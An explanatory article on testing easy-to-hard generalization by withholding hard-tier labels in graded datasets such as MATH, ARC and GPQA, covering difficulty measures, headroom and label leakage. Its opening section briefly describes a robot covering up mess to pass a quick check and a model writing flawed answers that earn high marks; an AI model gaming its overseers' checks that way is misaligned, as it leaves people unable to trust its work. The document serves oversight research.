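# Withholding the labels of a dataset's hardest tier to test methods trained on easy problems

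## What the test simulates and how it is set up

Machine learning researchers withhold the labels of a dataset's hardest tier to simulate a situation they cannot study directly. In that situation, people can check a model's answers to easy problems but not to the hard problems they most want solved. A label is a correct answer, or a human judgment of quality, attached to an example. Most ways of training a language model for a task need labels, and researchers also need them to measure how well the training worked.

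The technique simulates a shortage of answers to hard problems. Researchers take a dataset whose problems experts have already answered and graded by difficulty. They train a model with the answers to the easy problems and withhold the answers to the hardest ones until the end, when they use them to score the model on those problems.

### Why people cannot label some problems

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named the underlying difficulty scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Its owners want an office they would be happy with after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody has a few hours to spend on every training example, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on that signal can score well by covering up the mess.

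The robot's owners could reach the right verdict if they took the time, but later work mostly concerns cases where people might not, even with time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to keep providing reliable labels, rewards or critiques once models perform at roughly human level and beyond. In a 2025 list of research directions, the AI developer Anthropic names two problems besides the cost of expert time. Experts can disagree about a question even when they agree that it has an objective answer, and human overseers can make systematic mistakes. Expertise does not always help much, either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who have or are pursuing physics doctorates get as many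 as 40% of some specialized physics problems wrong.

Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones. Random errors tend to average out over enough examples, but the model treats a consistent error as part of the task. Anthropic compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher. The student can learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing that they are flawed.

Training on human approval goes wrong because the model learns to win approval. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the errors left after such training will resemble the ones human reviewers miss. Evaluation is also a problem. A researcher might train a model on easier problems and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but Bowkis and colleagues observe that nobody can measure this directly without a way to grade the hard answers.

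A *labeling gap* exists when people can label easy problems reliably but not the hard ones they care about. One response is an *easy-trained method*, meaning any method whose human labels all come from the easy problems. How well the resulting model does on the hard problems is its *easy-to-hard generalization*. Hase and colleagues give some reason to hope for a decent result. They suggest that a language model has already learned much of the relevant knowledge from the text it first trained on, and that easy examples draw this knowledge out in a way that depends little on difficulty. Testing this hypothesis requires hard problems with known answers.

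### Making a hard tier out of solved problems

Bowkis and colleagues recommend studying such tasks through stand-ins where someone does know the correct answer, such as questions that experts can judge easily but non-experts cannot. A graded dataset is a convenient stand-in because experts have already labeled it.

The MATH dataset is a convenient example. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced its 12,500 problems, which come from American high school competitions and each have a worked solution and a final answer. One of the easier problems is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is 7). In 2021, large language models solved 3.0% to 6.9% of the problems. Current models solve nearly all of them, so MATH is now more useful for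 explaining the test than for running it.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used MATH in this way. Their experiment follows five steps: grade, split, hide, train, score.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every problem in the MATH dataset a difficulty level from 1 to 5, following the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, while questions from the AIME, a much harder invitational exam, are level 5.

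Sun and colleagues then grouped levels 1–3 into an *easy tier* and levels 4–5 into a *hard tier*. The five levels occur in a ratio of roughly 1:2:2:3:3, so about 45% of the problems are in the easy tier. The dataset itself does not determine where to split the levels, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) criticizes earlier experiments for relying on such coarse divisions.

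To hide the labels, the experimenter removes everything but the question from each level 4–5 problem. This includes the worked solution, because it contains the final answer. The dataset then has one set of problems with known solutions and another with none, which Sun and colleagues compare to the position of mathematicians facing the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions of which six were still open at the time of their paper. The hidden answers are the *withheld labels*. In a clean version of the test, they are kept by a separate scorer, either a colleague or a program, that the people developing the method cannot consult while they work.

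The training step can use nearly any method, provided the labels come from the easy tier. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a model (continued its training on chosen examples) to write solutions to level 1–3 problems. They also trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores candidate solutions, on the same levels. For each hard problem, the first model wrote many solutions, and the reward model's scores determined which answer to submit. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so the ability to judge might extend further beyond the easy tier. In one version, people supplied only part of the supervision. They marked individual steps as right or wrong, but a base model of GPT-4 wrote the example solutions, which the makers of that data filtered for correct answers.

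A MATH solution ends with its answer in a box. A short program compares the contents of the box with the answer on file, treating 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, so no judge has to read the reasoning. The larger of the two models that Sun and colleagues used, with 34 billion parameters, reached 52.5% on 500 test problems when the reward model scored 1,024 solutions per problem. Because those 500 problems span all five levels, the relevant score for a labeling gap is the one on levels 4–5 alone, where Sun and colleagues found that the easy-trained reward model still gave a marked improvement.

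### Two kinds of expert label

The procedure uses expert knowledge in two forms, correct answers and difficulty ratings. The method learns from the correct answers in the easy tier, and the scorer uses those in the hard tier to evaluate it. The difficulty ratings determine which tier each problem belongs to, so researchers need a rating for every problem before training starts, including the problems whose answers they hide.

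In a real labeling gap, people would still have something like the difficulty rating, since they can often tell that a problem is beyond them without being able to solve it. They would lack the correct answers to the hard problems, so the simulation withholds those answers.

If the recorded answer to a hard problem is wrong, the scorer marks a correct solution as a failure and the measured score is too low. A wrong difficulty rating changes the test itself by putting a problem in the wrong tier. An easy problem rated too high makes the hard tier easier to pass. A hard problem rated too low enters the easy tier with its answer, which gives the method supervision that the test was meant to withhold.

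MATH rates each problem's difficulty relative to others in its subject, from level 1 for the easiest to level 5 for the hardest. Prealgebra as a whole is easier than Precalculus, so a level 3 Precalculus problem may well be harder than a level 4 Prealgebra problem. But splitting the dataset between levels 3 and 4 puts the Precalculus problem in the easy tier, with its answer attached, and the Prealgebra problem in the hard tier. The split therefore only roughly separates easy mathematics from hard mathematics.

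Some experiments have no difficulty ratings, and the researchers decide for themselves which task is harder. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, took their two tiers from separate datasets. The easy tier consists of statements that one number is larger than another. In several of their experiments, the hard tier consists of proposed solutions to grade-school word problems, which the model has to judge correct or incorrect. Few people would dispute that the second task is harder, but the tiers also differ in subject and format, so a failure to generalize could come from the difficulty, the subject or the format.

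### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose a model solves 40% of the level 4–5 problems after training on levels 1–3. This could be an excellent result, or the model might have solved 40% before that training. To tell which, Hase and colleagues run three versions of one model on the same hard problems.

The *floor* is the model's score with no labels for the task, usually from *zero-shot* prompting, where it gets the question and no solved examples. The *easy-trained arm* is the version that learns from easy-tier labels. The *ceiling* is the score of a version that learns from hard-tier labels, which would be unavailable in a real labeling gap. An easy-trained score near the floor means the easy labels contributed little, while a score near the ceiling means they were nearly as useful as hard labels. Hase and colleagues report the fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling that the easy-trained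 arm covers, which they call the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR).

The ceiling version must be trained on hard problems that are not in the final test, so researchers divide the hard tier into a training part and a test part. They use the answers to the training part only to train the ceiling version.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the larger model, allowed one attempt per problem, solved 35.4% of the 500 test problems after fine-tuning on all five levels and 32.2% after fine-tuning on levels 1–3 only. These figures cover all five levels, so the gap on levels 4–5 alone may differ. A method can also exceed the ceiling. When Sun and colleagues used their reward model trained on easy problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and the reward model scores its attempts, the result could beat ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset.

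### Two neighboring experiments

Researchers study the same problem with two other designs that are easy to confuse with this one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model produced. For example, GPT-4 learns from the labels of a model at the level of GPT-2. The strong model gets a label for every training problem, including the hard ones, but many of the labels are wrong, and it may copy the mistakes. A method trained on easy problems gets correct labels, but none for the hardest tier.

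In sandwiching, as Bowman and colleagues describe it, non-experts try to get reliable answers to hard problems from a model that is more capable than they are. They can use any AI help they like, and experts judge the results only at the end. Hidden-tier tests don't need these participants, but both designs can use an existing answer key, which replaced the experts in Bowman and colleagues' own trial.

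### What decides the meaning of a good score

A high score on levels 4–5 is evidence about labeling gaps only under two conditions, and the score itself cannot show whether either holds.

Because the withheld labels exist, they can reach the method in many ways. The competition problems in MATH circulated for years before they were collected into a dataset, so a language model may have been trained on the answers before the experiment began. Researchers can also leak information by checking scores during development and keeping whatever raises them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their results with the true answers many times while refining their methods. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model and about half of their language tasks out of that process. Even when no answer has leaked, a model may pick up on features that reveal a problem's tier.

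The hidden tier differs from problems that nobody can label, because every level 5 problem in MATH has a short, definite answer that somebody found. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems from across the dataset to a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the medalist solved 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic slips. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model, where there is no clear standard for a right answer and human judgment is flawed. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets are also tidier than real ones in ways that could make results look too good. Jan Leike, one of Burns's co-authors, writes in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that using weak-to-strong training on tasks nobody can evaluate involves a "leap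 of faith on generalization." Using a method trained on easy problems also requires such a leap, and its size depends on how much the hidden tier had in common with the real task.

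## Choosing a graded dataset and drawing the line between easy and hard

A hidden tier can stand in for problems that people cannot label, but only if its problems are hard in the relevant way. Datasets grade difficulty in different ways. A school science question might count as hard because 13-year-olds study it, because an expert rated it 3 out of 3, because it is long, or because a search program got it wrong in 2018. These grades often disagree, so the choice of grade largely determines which problems go in the hard tier.

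### Grades that somebody assigned

Competition mathematics problems often already have difficulty ratings. The five levels of MATH follow the ratings of the website Art of Problem Solving, and *Omni-MATH* (2024), a collection of olympiad problems, uses the site's contest ratings on a finer scale from 0 to 10. These ratings are informed opinions about how hard trained contestants will find a problem, and other people may struggle much more. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested six university students on 20 MATH problems, the gold medalist solved 18 and a student who disliked mathematics solved 8.

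Some grades on this scale come from language models, not people. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to act as an olympiad coach and rate problems from 1 to 10 by the Art of Problem Solving standard. The resulting levels look just like human ones, so it is worth checking whether a person or a model assigned them.

Questions can also be graded by school year, as in the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) list the grade, from 3rd to 9th, that the examiners who wrote each question assigned to it. They warn that difficulty overlaps substantially between grades, because every grade has both easy and hard questions.

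ARC is also divided into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set, but these make poor tiers for studying a labeling gap. A question went into the Challenge Set if two simple programs both got it wrong. One program searched a large body of web text for a sentence that matched the question and one of its answers. The other chose the answer whose words most often occur near the question's words. Both programs correctly answered that a barometer measures pressure, so that question is in the Easy Set. The Challenge Set includes a question about which property of a mineral can be determined by looking at it (luster), though a child with a mineral sample could probably answer it. The sets also barely differ by school grade, with 8th-grade questions making up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set. Hase and colleagues merged the two sets and split the questions by school grade and other human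 measures.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, has separate high school, college and professional versions of some subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) takes these levels from the exams that supplied the questions. High School Psychology resembles the Advanced Placement exam, for instance, while Professional Psychology uses practice questions for the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on the whole test, compared with an estimated 89.8% for experts. The levels therefore reflect real differences in education, but because they come from different exams, their questions may differ in style as well as difficulty.

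Hase and colleagues compared school level with five other human measures of difficulty. One is an expert's rating of the question. Another is the cognitive skill the question requires, on a five-level scale adapted from the psychologist Benjamin Bloom (remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing and evaluating). The other three are the number of words in the question, characters in the answer, and steps in a solution written by a person. These counts are objective and easy to collect, but they are only indirect signs of difficulty, since a question may be long just because it contains a long story.

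### Grades from people's results

A more direct approach is to record how often people solve each problem. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) did this for three of its six datasets. For mathematics contests, it used the percentage of students who solved each problem. But that percentage depends on who took the exam. The AIME is open only to students who qualify, so a problem that 40% of them solve is probably much harder than one that 40% solve on the AMC 8. Ding and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model that estimates both the students' ability and the problems' difficulty.

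For chess, Ding and colleagues used puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates puzzles as it rates players, by counting each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. If the person fails, the puzzle's rating rises, and it rises more if the person had a high rating. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a refinement of the Elo system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Ding and colleagues treated programming problems from the contest site Codeforces in the same way. The chess set alone has more than 76,000 puzzles, each rated on a continuous scale, so an experimenter can put the boundary between easy and hard almost anywhere.

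GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts, comes closest to measuring a labeling gap itself, because both experts and non-experts tried to answer its questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts scored only 34%, where guessing gives 25%, even with free use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Experts who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they identified in retrospect.

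GPQA's best-known subset, Diamond, contains 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Its withheld labels are therefore more trustworthy than the 65% figure suggests, since that figure describes the full set. GPQA's weakness for this purpose is that it has no natural easy tier. Experts rated its questions from easy undergraduate to postgraduate level, but even the lower end is beyond most people. An experimenter who wants questions that ordinary labelers can answer has to take them from another dataset, which may differ in subject and style.

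### Model difficulty and the Rasch model

All of these are measures of human difficulty. *Model difficulty* is how often language models fail a problem, and estimating it requires only their results. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated it with the Rasch model, a tool from educational testing. The Rasch model gives each test-taker an ability and each problem a difficulty, both on the same scale:

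P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The chance of solving a problem depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability and the problem's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 0.5. A test-taker with ability 1 has a 0.73 chance on a problem of difficulty 0 and a 0.27 chance on a problem of difficulty 2. Elo ratings follow the same curve in different units. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten times for every loss.

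Here the test-takers are language models. Kordi and colleagues used the right and wrong answers that thousands of models had given on a public leaderboard, including 5,611 models on 1,170 ARC questions. They then used software to find the model abilities and question difficulties that best explain those answers. If every model has answered every question, ranking the questions by estimated difficulty gives essentially the same order as ranking them by failure rate. The Rasch model also provides a scale on which distances are meaningful, and it can handle missing answers.

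A multiple-choice question complicates the formula, because even a hopeless test-taker is sometimes right. Ding and colleagues allowed for this by adding a minimum chance of success. With four options and a minimum of 0.25, the 0.27 above becomes 0.45. Kordi and colleagues tried a similar correction and dropped it, because it sometimes treated easy questions as lucky guesses and gave them a high difficulty. Their simpler version was very stable. When they used a random quarter of the models, the order of the problems hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.)

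That stability holds for one population of models. Newer models from the Qwen3 family, which were not used to estimate difficulty, also did worse on the problems rated harder, so the order carries over to some extent. But Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that a problem's difficulty could change as models improve. Difficulty for humans probably changes much more slowly.

### How weakly the measures agree

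These measures do not put problems in roughly the same order, so difficulty is not a single property. Hase and colleagues compared six human measures and one model-based measure, which is based on several small models' confidence in the right answer, and described the correlations among them as fairly low.

Kordi and colleagues found the same when they compared human measures with Rasch difficulty. Their highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of solution steps in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In MATH, the number of steps had a correlation of only −0.08. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28).

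Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 MATH problems, so their correlations show how well a measure orders problems within the hardest level, not whether level 5 problems are harder for models than level 1 problems. The correlations could well be stronger across all five levels. The 0.56 for answer length is doubtful because a caption in the paper's appendix describes the answer-length correlations as consistently negative.

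The disagreement is visible in individual questions. One 3rd-grade ARC question is about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving (it speeds up). This question was in the hardest tenth for language models, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An 8th-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river was in the easiest tenth.

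Ding and colleagues report much better agreement. They estimated difficulty from models' results and asked 50 people which of two problems was harder. The model-based order matched the majority verdict on 94% of GSM8K pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of pairs from Winogrande, a test of common sense, compared with 50% expected by chance. However, according to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's team had searched for the subset of models whose rankings best fit human judgments, so some of the agreement may come from that selection. The human verdicts were also uncertain, as many participants said they found the ARC and Winogrande pairs hard to rank. Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 Turbo was not a reliable proxy for human judgment, and its rankings agreed with the model-based order on only about 60% of the ARC and Winogrande pairs.

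Human grades still carry some information about what is hard for models, even though the correlations are weak. Hase and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, fell as problems got harder by nearly every measure they tried. Grades can predict average accuracy over several hundred questions fairly well even if they are poor predictors for any single question. A hard tier chosen by human difficulty will therefore usually be harder for the model too, but it will contain many problems that are easy for it.

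### Which measure fits which question

Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures are poorly suited to studying language models. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn how training on problems that models find easy affects the ones they find hard, as their own training experiment did. It does not follow for a labeling gap, which depends on what people can label. There is no gap when models fail a problem that any adult can answer, such as the one about the rolling ball, because somebody can write down the answer and train on it. A problem that few people can check does create a gap, even if models do well on it and its Rasch difficulty is low.

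Hase and colleagues note that problems can be hard for people in different ways. A problem may need specialized training, take a long time, leave people unsure of their answer, divide experts, or require an expensive procedure such as an experiment. A good measure of difficulty tracks whichever of these makes labels scarce in the real task.

| Measure | Example | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
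| Expert and non-expert accuracy | GPQA | Does the method work where non-experts cannot label, even with time and the web? |
| Solve rates and ratings | AMC contests, Lichess puzzles | How does performance change as fewer people could supply the answer? |
| School or exam level | ARC, MMLU | Can labels from people with less education replace labels from people with more? |
| Contest level | MATH | Does skill on standard problems extend to those that need more ingenuity? |
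| Solution steps | GSM8K | Does the method extend to longer chains of reasoning? |
| Model difficulty | Rasch scores | Does training carry over to problems that models tend to fail? |

The table omits question and answer length because they work better as secondary checks. They can also split a dataset badly. StrategyQA is a set of trivia questions whose answers are all "yes" or "no". Hase and colleagues left answer length out of their tests on it because splitting by the number of characters would have put all the "no" questions in one tier and all the "yes" questions in the other.

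No single measure captures every aspect of difficulty, so Hase and colleagues recommend testing with several. If a method succeeds when school grade defines the tiers but fails when expert ratings do, its success is weak evidence that it can handle difficulty in general. Hase and colleagues also included model difficulty because it can stand in for human difficulty when a weak model replaces the human labeler. It can also show whether the chosen hard tier is hard for models at all.

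### Where to put the boundary

After choosing a difficulty measure, the experimenter can separate easy from hard at fixed levels or at percentiles. Hase and colleagues did both. In GSM8K, they called problems with two or three steps easy and those with six to eleven steps hard. In ARC, grades 3–5 were easy and grade 8 was hard. For lengths and model difficulty, which have no natural levels, they called the bottom 30% of the range easy and the top 30% hard.

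A cutoff at a fixed level is easier to interpret, since "college" means roughly the same thing in any dataset, but it can produce tiers of very unequal size. A percentile cutoff makes tier sizes predictable, but "hard" then means only harder than the rest of the dataset, and an ordinary labeler may have little trouble with the hardest 30% of a simple dataset.

These cuts leave a middle tier, which Hase and colleagues excluded from both the easy and the hard data. Difficulty grades are noisy, and near the boundary even a small error can put a problem on the wrong side. Excluding the middle tier makes such mistakes less likely. In MATH, dropping level 3 would remove roughly a fifth of the problems. This isn't always possible. Hase and colleagues used only two levels of MMLU, high school and college, so they had no middle tier to remove.

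The hard tier usually limits the size of the experiment, because it has to supply both the training data for the ceiling and the final test. Hase and colleagues had 603 college-level questions from five science and mathematics subjects in MMLU. For methods that adjust or add parameters, they trained the ceiling version on 160 of these and tested on the other 443. They also trained the easy version on only 160 of their 1,143 high school questions, because a fair comparison requires equal amounts of training data.

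At an accuracy near 50%, a test of 443 questions has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points in either direction. If half of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions went to the ceiling version, the margin on the other half would be about 10 points, which could easily hide the whole effect of training. Teaching the model through examples in its prompt uses fewer questions. Hase and colleagues needed only ten examples for this on MMLU, which leaves nearly the whole hard tier for testing.

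### Headroom

A hard tier also needs *headroom*, meaning room for the score to rise above the untrained model's. If the model already solves 95% of the hard problems without any labels, even a perfect method can add only 5 points, and a useless method will still score about 95%. Researchers call a dataset *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

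The distance from floor to ceiling matters as much as the distance from floor to 100%. On ARC questions of all difficulties, Llama-2-70B scored 85.9% with no examples and 91.8% with ten randomly chosen ones. That gap is only 5.9 points, so a chance shift of 1 point would change the fraction recovered by about 17 percentage points. A tier can also be so hard that a model fails nearly every problem even after training on hard-tier labels, which leaves no gap to recover.

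Raising the boundary on the human scale and measuring the floor again is a safer way to create headroom than keeping only the questions that the model gets wrong. Some of the model's failures are due to chance, and almost any change to the model will reverse a few of them. For example, the search program that helped to select ARC's Challenge Set scored close to zero on it, because the set contains only questions that the program had failed. When Clark and colleagues gave the same program a different body of text to search, its score rose to about the level of random guessing. A method trained on easy problems could show a similar "improvement" without having learned anything.

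### What remains usable in late 2026

Graded datasets lose headroom as models improve, and most of the well-known ones have none left for the strongest models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models score above 90% on MMLU, about the level estimated for experts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, once chose the 1,324 level 5 problems in the MATH test set because they were still hard for models, which is no longer true. Epoch AI now describes GPQA as clearly saturated, along with many classic tests in mathematics, science and coding.

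The GPQA scores support this. Vals AI no longer runs *GPQA Diamond* on new models, and the top score on its page was 95.45% as of September 1, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reached 96.0% in the results published with it that month. At that score, a model misses about eight of the 198 questions, far too few for an experiment.

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, approached the maximum much faster. It has four tiers, with the hardest problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports scores of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. By June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) put the leading models at about 87% on Tiers 1–3 and Claude Fable 5 at roughly 88% on Tier 4, so Tier 4 was no harder for that model than the other tiers. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on Tier 4.

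Part of the rise came from better answer keys. In June, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and scores went up across the board. Some of the apparent headroom was correct solutions that had been marked wrong. The last few points of headroom on any older dataset may also be errors in the answer key.

Most researchers could not use FrontierMath as a hidden tier because almost all of its problems are private. According to systems-analysis.ru, the second version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, and only 12 of these 338 are public. Its companion set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it consists of unsolved research questions, so there are no known answers to withhold.

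Models still have room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions across many subjects. In OpenAI's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, both with tools. But it is a single hard set without graded tiers, so an experimenter would need to find easy questions elsewhere and match them in subject and format. The room for improvement is also shrinking with each new generation of models.

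None of these familiar datasets combines graded tiers, available answers and ample headroom for the strongest models. The continuous ratings in *Easy2Hard-Bench* may get around this, since an experimenter can keep raising the boundary between easy and hard until the untrained model starts to fail, provided that enough problems remain above it. The choice is much wider for smaller or older models, because headroom depends on the model being tested. MATH, MMLU and GPQA can all still serve for a model that does poorly on their hard tiers. Llama-2-70B, for example, scored 48.3% without examples on the MMLU science and mathematics questions, which left plenty of room for improvement.

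## Keeping the hidden answers out of training and model selection

An experimenter who withholds the answers to a dataset's hard problems still has access to them. *Label leakage* is any route by which these answers influence the method before the final scoring. The crudest route is training on them by accident. More often, they influence a decision about the method, such as when to stop training or which of two versions to develop further. If the answers were really unavailable, the experimenter would have to make those decisions without them.

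Experimenters can check each step of an experiment by asking whether they could still carry it out if the file of hard answers did not exist. Every step should pass except the final scoring and the training of the ceiling version, which use those answers by design.

### Choosing a version by its hard-tier score

Training produces many candidate models, because the training program saves a copy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, and the experimenter usually tries several prompts and *hyperparameters* (settings chosen by hand, such as the learning rate). The experimenter then has to pick one version, and doing so by accuracy on hard problems distorts the result in two ways.

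Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score on the hard tier partly selects for luck. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 40% and that the hard tier has 250 problems. Their measured scores will have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and if their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 46% on average. With a floor of 40% and a ceiling of 50%, a method that taught the model nothing would seem to close more than half the gap. Checkpoints from a single run share many of their mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it always inflates the method's result.

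Choosing a version on one set of hard problems and scoring it on another keeps luck in the selection from inflating the score. The other distortion remains, because the hard answers still helped to find a version that really is better at hard problems, which nobody could do in a real labeling gap, where those answers are unavailable.

Sun and colleagues' experiment on MATH has this second problem. They sampled 500 validation problems, separate from their 500 test problems, from all five difficulty levels. If the sample followed the dataset's mix of levels, about 270 of the validation problems were hard. They used validation accuracy to choose the best checkpoint of every reinforcement learning run and to decide when to stop, so answers from levels 4 and 5 helped determine how long the models trained.

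The effect was probably small. These models solved only 11% to 16% of the hard test problems, so most of the change in validation accuracy must have come from easy ones. Every reinforcement learning method in the comparison had the same advantage. Still, the choice of stopping point mattered, since one of the methods began to get worse in its third round of training.

Keeping only the validation problems from levels 1–3 would fix this and leave about 230 of the 500. However, accuracy on easy problems can be a poor guide to accuracy on hard ones. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, a round of reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the easy test problems from 44.1% to 50.4%, while accuracy on the hard ones went from 14.9% to 14.5%. An experimenter who looked only at the easy tier would have counted this as progress. People who really lacked labels for the hard problems would make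 the same mistake, so a faithful simulation has to allow it.

Burns and colleagues measured how much this kind of selection can help. In their weak-to-strong experiments, the strong model's true accuracy often rises at first, then falls as it begins to copy the weaker model's errors. When the two models are far apart in size, the fall can start before the strong model has seen all the training data once. Stopping at the peak helps, but finding the peak requires the true answers. They write that stopping there "cheats", and they report the result only to show how much overfitting reduces accuracy.

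Burns and colleagues express the gain as a fraction much like the Supervision Gap Recovered, but it starts from the weak supervisor's score instead of an untrained model's. On language tasks, using the true answers to decide when to stop training added 15 percentage points to this fraction compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with a legitimate rule that stops according to the weak labels on held-out examples. On data about which chatbot replies people prefer, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. Burns and colleagues note that luck may make their best accuracies, and so these gains, slightly too high.

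A method trained on easy problems has no wrong labels to copy, but it can overfit those problems, so its hard-tier accuracy may also peak early. The equivalent legitimate rule is to decide when to stop using held-out easy problems. It is simpler to fix the length of training in advance, as Burns and colleagues did with five passes through the data for chess puzzles and one pass for the preference data.

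Canavan and colleagues used probes, which score each statement based on the model's internal activations. Without labels, training can find a direction in those activations that separates statements into two groups, but it cannot determine which group is true. Canavan and colleagues settled this by choosing the sign with the higher AUROC, which takes true labels to compute. Flipping the sign turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, so this one bit of information can turn a reliably wrong method into a reliably right one. Choosing the sign this way also guarantees that every probe scores at least 0.5, even one with random weights.

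Canavan and colleagues' easy-trained probe did not need this help, because labeled easy statements had already fixed its sign. The leak therefore favored the unsupervised probes they compared it with and, if anything, made the easy-trained probe look worse than it was.

The choice of layer affected both kinds of probe. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a probe can read any one of them. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method, performed best on the original GSM8K problems. GSM8K supplies the hard tier in several of their experiments, so the choice relied on hard-tier labels. This choice may not have helped the easy-trained probe much, since the best layer can differ between methods.

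The experimenter can make both choices using the easy tier. Canavan and colleagues did something close to this when they combined many probes into one, weighting each by its AUROC on the easy dataset. Their formula gives a probe with an easy-tier AUROC of 0.9 about 55 times as much weight as one at chance. If a sign chosen this way is wrong on the hard tier, the AUROC there will be below 0.5. The experimenter should report that value unchanged, because the method would have failed in the same way in real use.

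The experimenter can write down the rule for each selection step before seeing any hard-tier results, then publish the hard-tier score of whatever the rule selects. Publishing the best hard-tier score next to it, clearly marked, shows how much higher the result would have been if the experimenter had improperly used hard-tier scores to choose.

### Preparing the training data

Hidden answers can also get into the training examples. Researchers often have a model write several solutions to each problem and keep only those that reach the correct final answer. This is fine for easy problems, whose answers the method may use. Doing the same for hard problems puts the withheld answers into the training data, because every solution kept contains one.

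Automatic rewards can also expose the hidden labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in reinforcement learning where a program provides the reward. The program usually compares the model's final answer with a reference or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Those reference answers and tests are labels, though the reward can look free of human supervision because no person labels anything during training. Using them on the hard tier gives the method information that the experiment was supposed to hide.

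Labels for individual solution steps can also carry information about the hidden answers. In Math-Shepherd, one dataset Sun and colleagues used, a program marks a step as good if solutions that continue from it tend to reach the right final answer. The step labels for a hard problem therefore depend on that problem's answer. Sun and colleagues used only levels 1–3 of this data to train their easy-only reward models.

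They also ran some reinforcement learning with the final answers to hard problems and marked those runs as not strictly easy-to-hard. The extra answers did not help. One model solved 10.7% of the hard test problems when trained with answers from all five levels, compared with 14.1% when the same procedure used only easy problems and their answers. Leaked answers do not necessarily raise the score, so a low score does not prove that none leaked.

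Even the easy solutions can bring in outside help, depending on which model wrote them. Sun and colleagues used a set of solutions from GPT-4 and a second set from ChatGPT. Their 34-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on easy problems only, solved 24.8% of the test problems with the GPT-4 set and 32.2% with the ChatGPT set. The 7.4-point difference is more than twice the 3.2 points that the model gained from adding the hard levels to the ChatGPT set. The two sets also differ in other ways, so which model wrote the solutions may not explain all of the difference.

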